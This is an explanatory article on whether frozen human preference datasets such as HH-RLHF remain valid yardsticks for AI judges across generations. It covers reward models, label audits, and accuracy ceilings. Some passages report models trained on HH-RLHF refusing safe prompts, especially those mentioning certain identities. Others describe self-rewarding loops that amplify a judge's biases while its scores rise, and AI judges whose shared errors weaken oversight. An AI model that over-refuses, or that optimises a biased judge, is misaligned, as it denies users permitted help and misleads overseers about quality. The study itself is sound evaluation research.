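# Fixed Human Preference Datasets as Long-Term Yardsticks for AI Models

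## What a frozen preference dataset is and what it is used to measure

A human preference dataset is a collection of prompts to a language model, each with two or more responses and a record of which response a person preferred. Developers build these datasets to train chatbots, because most people can tell which of two answers is better even if they can't write down what makes an answer good. Researchers also use them to score new systems. Two still used this way are Anthropic's HH-RLHF, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), and the Allen Institute for AI's RewardBench, described in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024).

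A frozen reference set is a preference dataset whose prompts, responses and labels no longer change. It is appealing because a score from 2024 and a score from 2026 are computed on exactly the same items. It is harder to establish whether the two scores also mean the same thing, and anyone who wants to keep using an old set has to do so.

### From a choice to a reward model

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, which may come from one model or from two, and picks the better one. The dataset stores the prompt and both responses as a preference pair, with the picked response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Some interfaces also let annotators mark a tie or rate the strength of their preference, and some have annotators rank four or more responses, which can be split into pairs (a ranking of four contains six). In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between responses at each turn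 of a conversation with a model, and Bai and colleagues used which response they preferred but not how strongly they preferred it.

Some pairs in a preference dataset record which response a person liked better, while others record which response is correct. RewardBench's coding items, for example, pair a correct program with a buggy one and mark the correct one "chosen". Both kinds of label use the same format, but a third person can check the second kind against fact, and the reliability of the two kinds changes differently over time.

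A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training needs a link between those numbers and the annotators' choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ = r(A) − r(B).

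Suppose a reward model gives the chosen response a score of 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The score difference Δ is then 1, and the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73. Training minimises the loss, log(1 + exp(−Δ)), which is 0.31 here. If the scores were swapped, Δ would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to Δ is one minus the probability, so it is almost three times as large for the wrongly ranked pair as for the correctly ranked one. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the annotators' choices.

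The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, so the average raw scores of different reward models can't be meaningfully compared. The formula also treats disagreement as random. If 73 people in 100 would pick A, the best-fitting difference is about 1, whatever reasons the other 27 had.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

A model can memorise the pairs it trained on, so its builders set some pairs aside before training as a held-out split. Bai and colleagues trained on 95% of their main data and tested on the other 5%. They switched to a 65/35 split when they needed more test pairs to check whether annotators picked the higher-scored response as often as the formula predicts.

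A reward model rates the chosen and the rejected response separately, and the pair counts as a win if the chosen one gets the higher score. Accuracy is the share of wins, so 720 wins on 1,000 pairs make 72%, while random guessing would average 50%. A general-purpose language model can take the same test if its prompt asks which response is better or asks for a score for each, so its accuracy can be compared with a reward model's. The score expected from guessing depends on the test's format. RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly offers four responses with one correct, and guessing on those items averages 25%.

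The percentage counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. It can also stay the same when a judge's decisions change. On a set of 1,000 pairs, a newer judge that gets 50 more pairs right and 50 others wrong still scores 72%, although it decides a tenth of the set differently. As an estimate for further pairs of the same kind, 72% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way on 1,000 pairs and about nine on 100.

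### Two uses of a frozen set

The familiar use of a frozen preference dataset is to rank models on a leaderboard. Lambert and colleagues ranked more than 80 models this way with RewardBench. Every model is scored on the same items at roughly the same time, and the reader wants to know the order, so a flaw in the dataset that lowers every score by two points doesn't affect the result.

The second use is comparing judges across model generations. A generation is one round of training, after which the new model may produce or judge data for the next. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives the clearest account of this use. If a company monitors its chatbot with an AI judge and the scores fall, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has changed, since the judge's supplier can update it without telling anyone. Li proposes freezing a set of human-rated responses before monitoring starts, having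 the current judge rescore them at regular intervals, and tracking the gap between its scores and the human ones. Changes to the chatbot can't affect those old responses, so a change in the gap means that the judge has changed. When Li replaced one version of a Google model with another as judge, the average scores of unchanged responses shifted by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li works with graded ratings, but the reasoning also applies to preference pairs and accuracy. Tracking models over time requires a more reliable dataset than ranking them on a leaderboard does. The ranking stays the same if every model loses two points on the same day, but someone comparing scores from 2024 and 2026 needs to know what a two-point gain means.

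### Why the check has to come from outside the loop

Comparisons over time matter more because judges are often not built afresh from human labels. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which a single model writes responses and judges them. For each new prompt, the model writes four responses and scores each out of five, averaging the scores from three attempts. The best and worst responses become a preference pair, and the next model trains on these pairs. That model then writes and scores the data for its successor. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis of such loops, studies the extreme case, in which the reward is the log-probability that the current model assigns to a response and no new human labels are used.

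Suppose people like long and short answers equally well, but the judge consistently gives long ones an extra half point. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model that is retrained repeatedly on outputs selected using a fixed reward function. When there are many candidates to choose from, each round multiplies the probability of an output by the exponential of its reward and then rescales. In the example, the odds of a long answer grow by a factor of 1.65 each round. If half the answers are long at the start, 92% are long after five rounds.

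By the judge's own scores, this is a success, since the average extra credit for length has risen from 0.25 to 0.46 points, but people are no better served than before. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the expected exponential of the reward rises in every round as long as the outputs still differ in reward, and that it converges to its maximum. The proof applies to whatever reward is used for selection, whether or not that reward is accurate. In their experiments with generated images, the loop amplified the reward model's biases. Scores from the current judge would therefore rise whether the judge is good or bad.

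A second AI judge is a useful check only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose two judges each pick the right response 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs. If their errors are identical, they agree on every pair but are still right only 80% of the time. The evidence points towards shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same answer if they are more accurate overall or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as capability rises, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared prompted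 language models with specialised decision models and found that the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses the term "meta-evaluation drift" for AI judges becoming more consistent with one another while moving away from human judgement.

Checking the judge therefore requires labels that the loop did not produce. Yuan and colleagues used human rankings of responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and kept those rankings out of training. Their three successive judges ordered pairs as people had in 78.7%, 80.4% and 81.7% of cases. So the loop did not damage the judge in this run, which nobody could have known without the human rankings. This is only modest reassurance, because the run covered three rounds in a single setting and the rankings came from the same source as the examples that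 had taught the first model to judge. The average response also more than doubled in length during the run, which the researchers say needs to be better understood because longer answers tend to get higher marks.

### What the comparison takes for granted

The second use assumes that a change in the score reflects a change in the judge. This is nearly true by definition, because the prompts, responses and labels are fixed, so if the testers also keep their procedure the same, only the judge can vary. But users of a frozen set want to measure drift, meaning a change over generations in how closely the judge's choices match what people want. To infer drift from the score, they must also assume that the old labels still reflect what people want and that the new judge has had no earlier exposure to the items. Li states the first of these conditions explicitly, noting that if the standard of quality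 shifts, the scores lose their meaning until someone refreshes the set.

Several things can make changes in a judge's score on the set differ from changes in its real accuracy. Noisy labels shrink measured gains from the start. If one label in five is wrong at random, a judge that becomes right ten percentage points more often gains only six on the set. Leakage, any route by which the set's content or answers reach the systems later scored on it, raises the score without improving accuracy on fresh pairs. Saturation hides real improvements once the leading judges all have similar scores near the top.

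Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that a judge can lose agreement with people, even if nobody has altered it, because users have begun to bring it different cases. A frozen set cannot detect this decline because its items predate the change. The judge's score on them stays the same, apart from random variation, while its verdicts on current conversations get worse.

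Human standards can change as well. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers' ratings of different models were closer together than in an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a technical setting, but said the workers might also have come to expect more after weeks with better models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this possibility mathematically, with people's preferences shifting slightly towards the latest model's output. The shift is an assumption, but they cite experiments in which biased writing assistants changed users' opinions. If preferences do shift this way, a judge that matches people's current preferences can score lower on an old dataset than one that matches their earlier preferences.

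How exposed a dataset is to each of these problems depends heavily on where its labels came from. The table lists the most relevant datasets. SHP is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations, and MT-Bench is a test of chatbots in multi-turn conversations. The counts for OpenAI's summaries and SHP cover the test portions that Lambert and colleagues used. AI judges settled some of the labels in RewardBench 2, so that part of the dataset depends at least partly on the kind of AI judgment it might be used to check.

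| Dataset | Year | Source of the labels | Size or make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarisation comparisons | 2020 | People comparing two summaries | 9,000 test pairs |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | Crowdworkers talking to a model | About 162,000 pairs |
| SHP | 2022 | Votes by Reddit users | 1,741 test pairs |
| MT-Bench judgments | 2023 | People comparing chatbots' answers | Conversations of more than one turn |
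| RewardBench | 2024 | Choices by the builders or older datasets, verified by people | 2,985 pairs, plus older test sets |
| PPE | 2024 | Human votes in one part, known correct answers in the other | Two separately scored parts |
| RM-Bench | 2024 | Known correct answers | Pairs covering several skills |
| JudgeBench | 2024 | Known correct answers | Pairs with one right and one wrong answer |
| RewardBench 2 | 2025 | AI judges, checking programs, majority votes or manual checks, depending on the domain | About 1,870 prompts, most with four responses |

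## Checking what the labels record: the case of HH-RLHF

A label in a preference dataset is someone's answer to a question. Before trusting a score on an old dataset, users need to know what the question was, who answered it, and whether other people would give the same answer for the same pairs. HH-RLHF is a good dataset to practise these checks on because Anthropic described in detail how it collected the data, and several outside groups have since re-examined the labels.

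### How Anthropic collected the labels

Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons using slightly different versions of one chat interface. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest response at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour, known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful response. In the harmlessness data, the response stored as "chosen" is therefore the one the crowdworker did not pick.

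In both collections, the conversation continued from the response that the worker picked. Helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations got worse, because each turn built on the more harmful of two responses. Many harmlessness pairs therefore come from conversations that had already turned harmful, and both responses may be bad. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully exploit the model, but they advised others who want to train harmless models to steer conversations in a less harmful direction.

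The researchers didn't define "helpful" or "harmful" for the workers. They hoped that data reflecting varied intuitions would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A "chosen" label in the helpfulness data is therefore weak evidence that a response is true.

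Most of the data came from US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. When the researchers first reviewed the workforce, about 20 people had supplied roughly 80% of the data. The researchers assessed these people mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept a select group for the rest of the project. They did not screen anyone for agreement with other annotators, and in a later check, crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of pairs.

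Because so few people produced so much of the data, one person's habits can affect thousands of labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some annotations aren't preferences, because people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. When the researchers filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Repeating that test on HH-RLHF would require knowing which worker gave which label, but the public files contain only the texts of the pairs.

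Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which a worker had marked the preference as the weakest kind, and otherwise ignored preference strength. As a result, HH-RLHF contains no ties and fewer close calls than the workers saw.

The data came in three tranches:

- The base tranche has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming ones. The responses came from an early model that had no training on human preferences.
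- The rejection-sampling tranche has 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-teaming ones. The model usually wrote 16 candidate responses, and a reward model trained on the base tranche selected among them before workers saw any.
- The online tranche has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming. The responses came from models trained by reinforcement learning to score well with a reward model, and Anthropic updated these models roughly every week for about five weeks.

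Almost all the harmlessness labels therefore compare responses from the weakest model in the project. The later helpfulness labels compare better responses, which are harder to rank. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly.

They also found that a reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. Helpfulness and harmlessness need separate scores, because the more helpful response is often the less harmless one, and a single accuracy figure for all of HH-RLHF changes with the mix of pairs in the test.

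### What the "harmless" choices contain

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) developed a set of categories from 400 red-teaming conversations, then sorted by hand a random 10% (4,200) of the 42,000 chosen "harmless" responses. They accepted the workers' notions of harm and classified only how the model handled the provocation.

In 11.8% of the conversations the response was acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5% the response was harmless only because the model produced nonsense, repeated the question or said that it didn't understand. In the remaining 43.7% the response was harmful. Some of these responses explicitly answered the red-teamer's request, and others expressed harmful opinions about minorities. They are labeled "chosen" because the alternative was worse.

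The labels may still be correct despite the audit's findings, because workers had to compare two responses, and a less harmful response is the correct pick even if it is still harmful. But a score based on these labels is harder to interpret. If every label is correct, a judge that recognises every acceptable refusal but guesses on the other pairs would score 56%, while one that gets every acceptable refusal wrong but ranks failures and lesser harms perfectly would score 88%. Most people would want the first judge to oversee a chatbot, despite its much lower score on HH-RLHF.

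Training models on the labels shows what the labels reward. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small language models with direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They chose old models without extensive safety training so that any new caution would come from the data. After training on all of HH-RLHF, GPT-2 Large refused 61% of unsafe test prompts, compared with 0.08% after training on the helpfulness data alone. It also refused 34% of safe prompts, compared with 0.1%. The word "sorry" appeared in a fifth of its outputs, often in replies saying that it hadn't understood. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the apparent gain in safety comes from the model imitating a failure to understand.

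Some of the refusals were linked to particular words in the prompts. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming data, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness data. Removing all pairs whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 Large and from 26% to 21% for a second model, but did not reduce them for the third. A current judge can do without such shortcuts more easily than GPT-2 Large, but we can't tell from its accuracy on HH-RLHF whether it uses them.

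The provocations also vary widely in severity. Some red-teamers asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write in alphabet soup. Pairs from both kinds of exchange count equally towards accuracy.

Only one person sorted each conversation, and the annotators were the researchers themselves. When they sorted 400 conversations a second time, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The sizes of the three categories hardly changed, so the overall percentages are more reliable than the category assigned to any single conversation.

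### How many labels GPT-4 reversed

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, checked the comparisons in HH-RLHF and released a cleaned version of the dataset, CHH-RLHF. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, with no human annotators, to relabel the pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair four times without being told which response the worker had preferred. A pair counted as "Same" if at least three of the four verdicts matched the original label. The paper defines "Opposite" in almost the same words, which must be a slip, since the two categories would then be identical. The counts fit only if "Opposite" means that GPT-4 preferred the originally rejected response at least three times.

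Liu and colleagues kept both categories and used GPT-4's judgment as the new label. They removed pairs on which GPT-4's judgments tied two to two, pairs with an empty response or two identical responses, and pairs whose chosen response was toxic. The reversal rates below are calculated from their counts for the test data, as shares of the pairs they kept.

| Test tranche | Label confirmed | Label reversed | Pairs removed | Reversal rate |
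|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, base | 1,706 | 539 | 96 | 24% |
| Helpful, rejection sampling | 1,764 | 827 | 155 | 32% |
| Helpful, online | 584 | 479 | 71 | 45% |
| Harmless, base | 799 | 485 | 1,023 | 38% |

Liu and colleagues removed 1,023 of the 2,307 harmlessness pairs. The chosen response was toxic in 903 of the removed pairs, or 39% of all 2,307. That is close to the 43.7% of choices that Chehbouni and colleagues found harmful by reading them.

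The reversal rates for the helpfulness data rise from one tranche to the next. If GPT-4's verdicts were unrelated to the workers' choices, the rate would be 50%, so on the online tranche the two agree little more often than they would by chance. The most likely reason is that the responses had become hard to tell apart. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured how similar the two responses in each pair are and found many more near-matches in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. They also added random errors to the labels of four datasets and trained reward models on them. The models' predictions moved towards 50/50 faster for HH-RLHF and one other dataset. Shen et al. took this as a possible sign that HH-RLHF had more errors to begin with.

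Errors on this scale are easy to miss when a dataset is used only for training. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models that Shen and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF still reached between 79% and 93% of their best accuracy. Label errors matter more in a test set, because random errors shrink measured gains. If every reversed label were such an error, a judge that improved by ten points would appear to improve by about five points on the helpful base tranche and one on the online tranche.

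However, part of the 38% for harmlessness comes from a difference in criteria rather than from mistakes. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while the workers had judged one or the other. For example, one response in a red-teaming pair might be mildly harmful and the other might be "I don't understand." The second is better on harmlessness alone, but GPT-4 may prefer the first when helpfulness counts for half.

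The prompt also always listed the originally chosen response first. If GPT-4 tends to favor the first response, the table understates the true reversal rates, and if it tends to favor the second, the table overstates them. Asking four times in the same order can't reveal such a bias. Swapping the responses in two of the four runs would have revealed it without adding any runs.

### Why people disagree with the labels

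A reversal rate measures disagreement but doesn't explain it. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons by combining a vote among reward models with a smaller study of human readers. They counted how many of eight reward models from near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard agreed with each HH-RLHF label. None agreed with 7.1% of the labels, and between one and three agreed with another 18.7%, so more than a quarter of the labels had the support of three models or fewer. That share was 39% for harmlessness and 21% for helpfulness.

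Yeh and colleagues then drew 160 pairs, 40 from each of four levels of support, and had three people judge each one. As in the original labelling, the annotators had no strict definitions of helpful and harmless, but this time they could answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they had to explain their choice. Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability from the 480 judgements and explanations.

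One source is plain mislabelling. In one example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The chosen response suggested board games again, while the rejected one offered dancing, hiking and cooking together. Three more sources involve differences between people. Some questions are highly subjective, such as a request for travel tips from someone whose tastes the model doesn't know. Annotators may also apply different criteria, with one preferring a direct answer and another a follow-up question. Or they may agree on a response's faults but set different thresholds for their severity.

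The last two sources are pairs in which both responses give harmful advice and pairs in which both are irrelevant or misinformed. A worker without a "both are bad" option has to pick one anyway, perhaps because of a trivial detail. "Both are bad" verdicts were especially common in the harmlessness data, as one would expect from conversations that had already gone wrong.

Among pairs where no reward model supported the label and the human majority also opposed it, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to mislabelling. Among pairs where the three annotators disagreed, they attributed only 2% to mislabelling and 94% to subjective questions, criteria and thresholds. A label that every reward model rejects is therefore often a mistake, but disagreement among people usually doesn't come from a labelling error. These percentages come from a small sample, and the 64% excludes unsupported pairs where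 the annotators sided with the original label. Yeh and colleagues' cleaned dataset, HH-Clean, still reverses every label that no reward model supported, so it must reverse some correct ones.

HH-RLHF is not unusually bad by this test. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70–80% of pairs in four of five other preference datasets. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a set of programming pairs, where errors such as missing features are easier to spot. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for UltraFeedback, one of the four, so careless crowdworkers can't fully explain the disagreement.

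### Whether a newer model may correct the labels

One objection to CHH-RLHF and HH-Clean is that they no longer serve as a human reference, because once a model has rewritten the labels, accuracy measures agreement with that model.

The counts from Liu and colleagues show how large the effect can be. On the helpful base pairs they kept, GPT-4's majority verdict matches 76% of the original labels and 100% of the cleaned labels, because GPT-4 produced the cleaned labels. In the online tranche, agreement rises from 55% to 100% for the same reason. If a later judge were better than GPT-4, it would lose a point on the cleaned labels each time it correctly disagreed with GPT-4, while a judge with GPT-4's biases would gain a point for repeating the error. The highest scorer that Liu and colleagues tested on the cleaned data was Starling-34B, from a family of reward models whose developers used AI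 feedback. It may be the best of the ten they compared, but having similar preferences to GPT-4 would produce the same result.

Using a committee of reward models instead of a single one helps less than it would if the models made independent errors. Yeh and colleagues chose their eight models by their scores on RewardBench, which is itself a fixed reference set, and they note that such models are typically trained on datasets like UltraFeedback. Models trained on similar labels can all make the same mistake.

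Evidence that cleaning improves the data often has the same weakness. On 77% of 100 prompts, a model trained on HH-Clean did at least as well as one trained on the original data, but the judge was GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Yeh and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 72% for a model trained and tested on the original data to 83% for one trained and tested on HH-Clean. But the test data changed along with the training data, and the cleaning had removed many pairs that were hard for reward models. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, acknowledges that no ground truth exists for whether a preference label is correct, so it measures how well models trained on the cleaned data behave. It calls for a benchmark with partly verified labels so that researchers can check cleaning directly.

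*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave the models that labelled preference pairs nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, along with up to eight worked examples from a trusted "gold" set. This ties the models' labels more closely to human judgement and makes sense for training data, which no team could label by hand at that scale. It isn't enough for relabelling a reference set, because the labels still depend on the model in every case that the guidelines and examples leave open, and those are the cases in which judges differ.

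The defensible use of a newer model is to select pairs for people to recheck. Yeh and colleagues suggest this for collecting new data, where annotators would recheck any label that contradicts every reward model's prediction, and harder pairs would get more annotators. The same approach suits an old dataset, provided people also review a random sample of pairs on which the model and the old label agree. If they review only the pairs that the model has flagged, they will find only the errors that the model can detect, and every correction will move the labels towards the model's predictions.

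### An audit procedure

Before looking at any pairs, the auditors should write down the question that the original annotators answered. HH-RLHF needs two versions of this question, one for each collection. Without this step, the auditors will end up judging by today's standards and be unable to separate old mistakes from changed expectations about, for example, when a model should refuse.

If auditors find that a share p of n randomly drawn labels is wrong, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 pairs, the margin is at most about five percentage points either way. That is precise enough for most decisions, but each tranche needs its own sample of 400, because an average over HH-RLHF would hide the difference between a tranche at 24% and one at 45%. The four test tranches therefore need 1,600 of their roughly 8,500 pairs. Two people should judge every pair independently,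 and a third should judge the pairs on which they differ. If they differ on three pairs in ten, the audit takes 3,680 judgements, or a little over 120 hours at two minutes each.

Auditors who use a model to flag suspicious pairs can draw half the sample from the flagged pairs, but they must then weight the results by each group's share of the tranche. Suppose the model flags a quarter of a tranche, and people overturn 60% of the flagged labels they check and 10% of the unflagged ones. The estimated error rate is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10% = 22.5%. Using the unweighted average, 35%, would lead auditors to reject a tranche they should keep.

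The auditors should see the two responses in random order, without the old label. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, offers a good example for the next step. Its annotators first recorded a preference and a written reason, then saw an AI-generated comparison of the two responses and could revise their answer. The comparison can help annotators notice what they missed without influencing their first judgement. The researchers also reviewed every item marked "unsure" by hand, dropped it once they had confirmed the doubt, and removed answers that annotators had clearly rushed. An audit should store both the first and the revised answer. If auditors nearly always revise towards the AI's view without naming something they had missed, the first answers are the safer reference.

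Five questions cover the faults found in HH-RLHF:

1. Are there two different, complete responses to a prompt that makes sense?
2. Which response is better on the original question, or are both good or both bad?
3. Would the better response be acceptable on its own?
4. Did the better response win on merit, or only because the model failed to answer?
5. Does the choice rest on something another reader could check, or on taste?

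The answers lead to one of four actions on the pair. People should change a label only when they have found an error and can say what it is.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| A response is empty, or the two are identical | Drop |
| Most auditors say that both are good or both are bad | Drop |
| Most auditors confirm the label, and the chosen response is acceptable | Keep |
| Most auditors confirm the label, but the chosen response is harmful or a failure to answer | Keep, but score separately |
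| Most auditors oppose the label and point to a checkable error | Relabel, and record the reason |
| Auditors oppose the label or split over taste, criteria or thresholds | Keep the old label, and store the votes |
| Auditors can't decide after a second look | Drop |

The audit should also count the prompts by topic, since correctly labelled prompts can still be about the wrong topics. The helpfulness conversations in HH-RLHF lean towards topics such as cooking, history and holidays. *Value Imprint* (2024), which introduced a method for classifying the human values in preference datasets, found that information seeking and wisdom or knowledge dominated, while prosocial and pro-democratic values were underrepresented. A judge's score on such data is poor evidence of how it would handle a dispute between neighbours.

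The pairs outside the sample still have their old labels, and the audit does not justify reversing those in bulk. The options are to keep the whole tranche, drop it, or shrink the reference set to the pairs that people have checked. Setting a maximum error rate in advance makes this choice easier. At an error rate of 25%, random mistakes halve the measured size of any real improvement in a judge, so a tranche above that level is hard to defend as a measure of change over time. Only checkable errors should count towards the limit, because disagreements over taste have no right answer.

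A set with corrected labels is a new reference set and needs a new version number. Scores on the old version don't carry over, so every judge in the comparison has to be rerun. The old labels should stay in the file next to the new ones so anyone can compute accuracy on both. If a newer judge beats an older one on the corrected labels but not on the originals, the improvement depends on the corrections, and the next step is to read the recorded reasons for them.

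## Working out the highest score the labels allow

A judge can't score 100% on labels from people who disagree, even if none of them made a mistake. If 70 people in 100 prefer response A, a label from one person chosen at random will be B 30% of the time, and no judge can predict which labels those will be. The label ceiling is the highest accuracy any judge can expect on a dataset, given this disagreement. Anyone comparing model generations needs at least a rough estimate of it, because if a judge's score has stayed at 72% for three generations, the judge may have stopped improving or the labels may not allow a higher score.

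### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers response A in some pair. Two annotators picked at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

A judge gives the same answer whichever annotator supplied the label. If it picks A, it matches the label with probability p, and if it picks B, with probability 1 − p. Its best strategy is to pick the response most annotators prefer, which matches the label with probability max(p, 1 − p).

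| Share preferring A | Two annotators agree | Best judge matches one label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dataset builders usually publish only the average agreement over all pairs, a, so the ceiling has to be worked out from that. If m is the larger share on a pair, max(p, 1 − p), then agreement on that pair is m² + (1 − m)². Setting this equal to a and solving for m gives (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, which is the ceiling for the whole set if every pair has the same split. If the splits vary, the ceiling is lower, because the square root flattens as agreement rises. A pair with above-average agreement therefore raises the ceiling by less than a pair equally far below average lowers it.

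The ceiling can't fall below a, however. The minority share 1 − m is at most m, so (1 − m)² is at most m(1 − m), and m² + m(1 − m) is simply m. Agreement on a pair is therefore never higher than the best judge's chance of matching the label, and the two are equal only if the annotators are unanimous or evenly split. For a whole set,

a ≤ label ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

The two ends are never more than 12.5 percentage points apart. Gooding and Mansoor's *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives two examples from OpenAI's summarisation comparisons that illustrate the lower end. In one pair, 22 people split 11 to 11, and in the other all 22 preferred the same summary. If every pair in a set is either evenly split or unanimous, the set's ceiling equals its agreement. A set is at the upper end if its annotators split in the same proportion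 on every pair, say 18 to 4.

The derivation assumes that the annotators come from one pool and judge independently, and that each label in the test set comes from one person.

### Two worked cases

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the people who labelled training data for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. The ceiling is 72.6% if the labellers are unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. It rises to (1 + √(2 × 0.726 − 1)) / 2, or 83.6%, if they split 83.6 to 16.4 on every pair. Allowing for the margin of error widens the range to between 71.1% and 84.7%.

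A judge that scores 72% on such labels could be at the ceiling or almost 12 points below it. If its successor also scores 72%, nobody can tell from the agreement figure alone whether progress has stopped.

For HH-RLHF, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers puts the highest possible score between 63% and 75.5%. At the lower end, annotators would be unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. This calculation is only an illustration, because the researchers and crowdworkers are different groups. If the members of each group always agreed among themselves but the groups differed on 37% of pairs, agreement between the groups would still be 63%, yet a judge that had learned the crowdworkers' preferences could match every one of their labels.

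The upper end therefore doesn't hold for HH-RLHF, but the lower end does, apart from sampling error. Researchers are judges too, so if they match the crowdworkers' labels 63% of the time, the best possible judge must do at least as well on the same pairs.

### Why a judge can score higher than people agree

Lambert and colleagues write that HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summarisation data have accuracy ceilings of between 60% and 70% because annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues report agreement rates in roughly that range, but the ceiling can be higher than the agreement rate. Agreement compares one person's answer with another's, so the quirks of both people lower it. A judge trained on thousands of labels can learn to predict the majority answer. If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, two of them agree 62.5% of the time, while a judge that always picks the majority answer matches 75% of labels.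 It therefore outscores individual people using only information that the group already has.

Bai and colleagues found a similar gap on the HHH evaluation, a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their reward model, which they call a preference model, scored 86%, while another project had reported a mean human score of 75%.

They found a smaller gap when they compared researchers, crowdworkers and preference models on about 320 pairs from the HH-RLHF test data. The models agreed most with the crowdworkers, whose choices they had been trained to predict. But the largest model also agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, so agreement between the two groups was not a ceiling for the model.

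With 320 pairs, though, the 95% margin of error on a figure of 63% is 5.3 points either way, so the true agreement could be anywhere from about 58% to 68%. Even if both groups had come from one pool, the upper end of the ceiling could then be anywhere between 70% and 80%. A slight lead for the model could easily be due to chance. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the model's accuracy on it was several percent lower than on the full test set. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the size of the gap, though it illustrates the arithmetic well.

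The usual margin of error also holds only if pairs are independent. A conversation in HH-RLHF typically contains about four comparisons, and a judge that misreads the conversation may get several of them wrong. If results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error for a test set of whole conversations grows by about a quarter.

### Agreement on HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summaries

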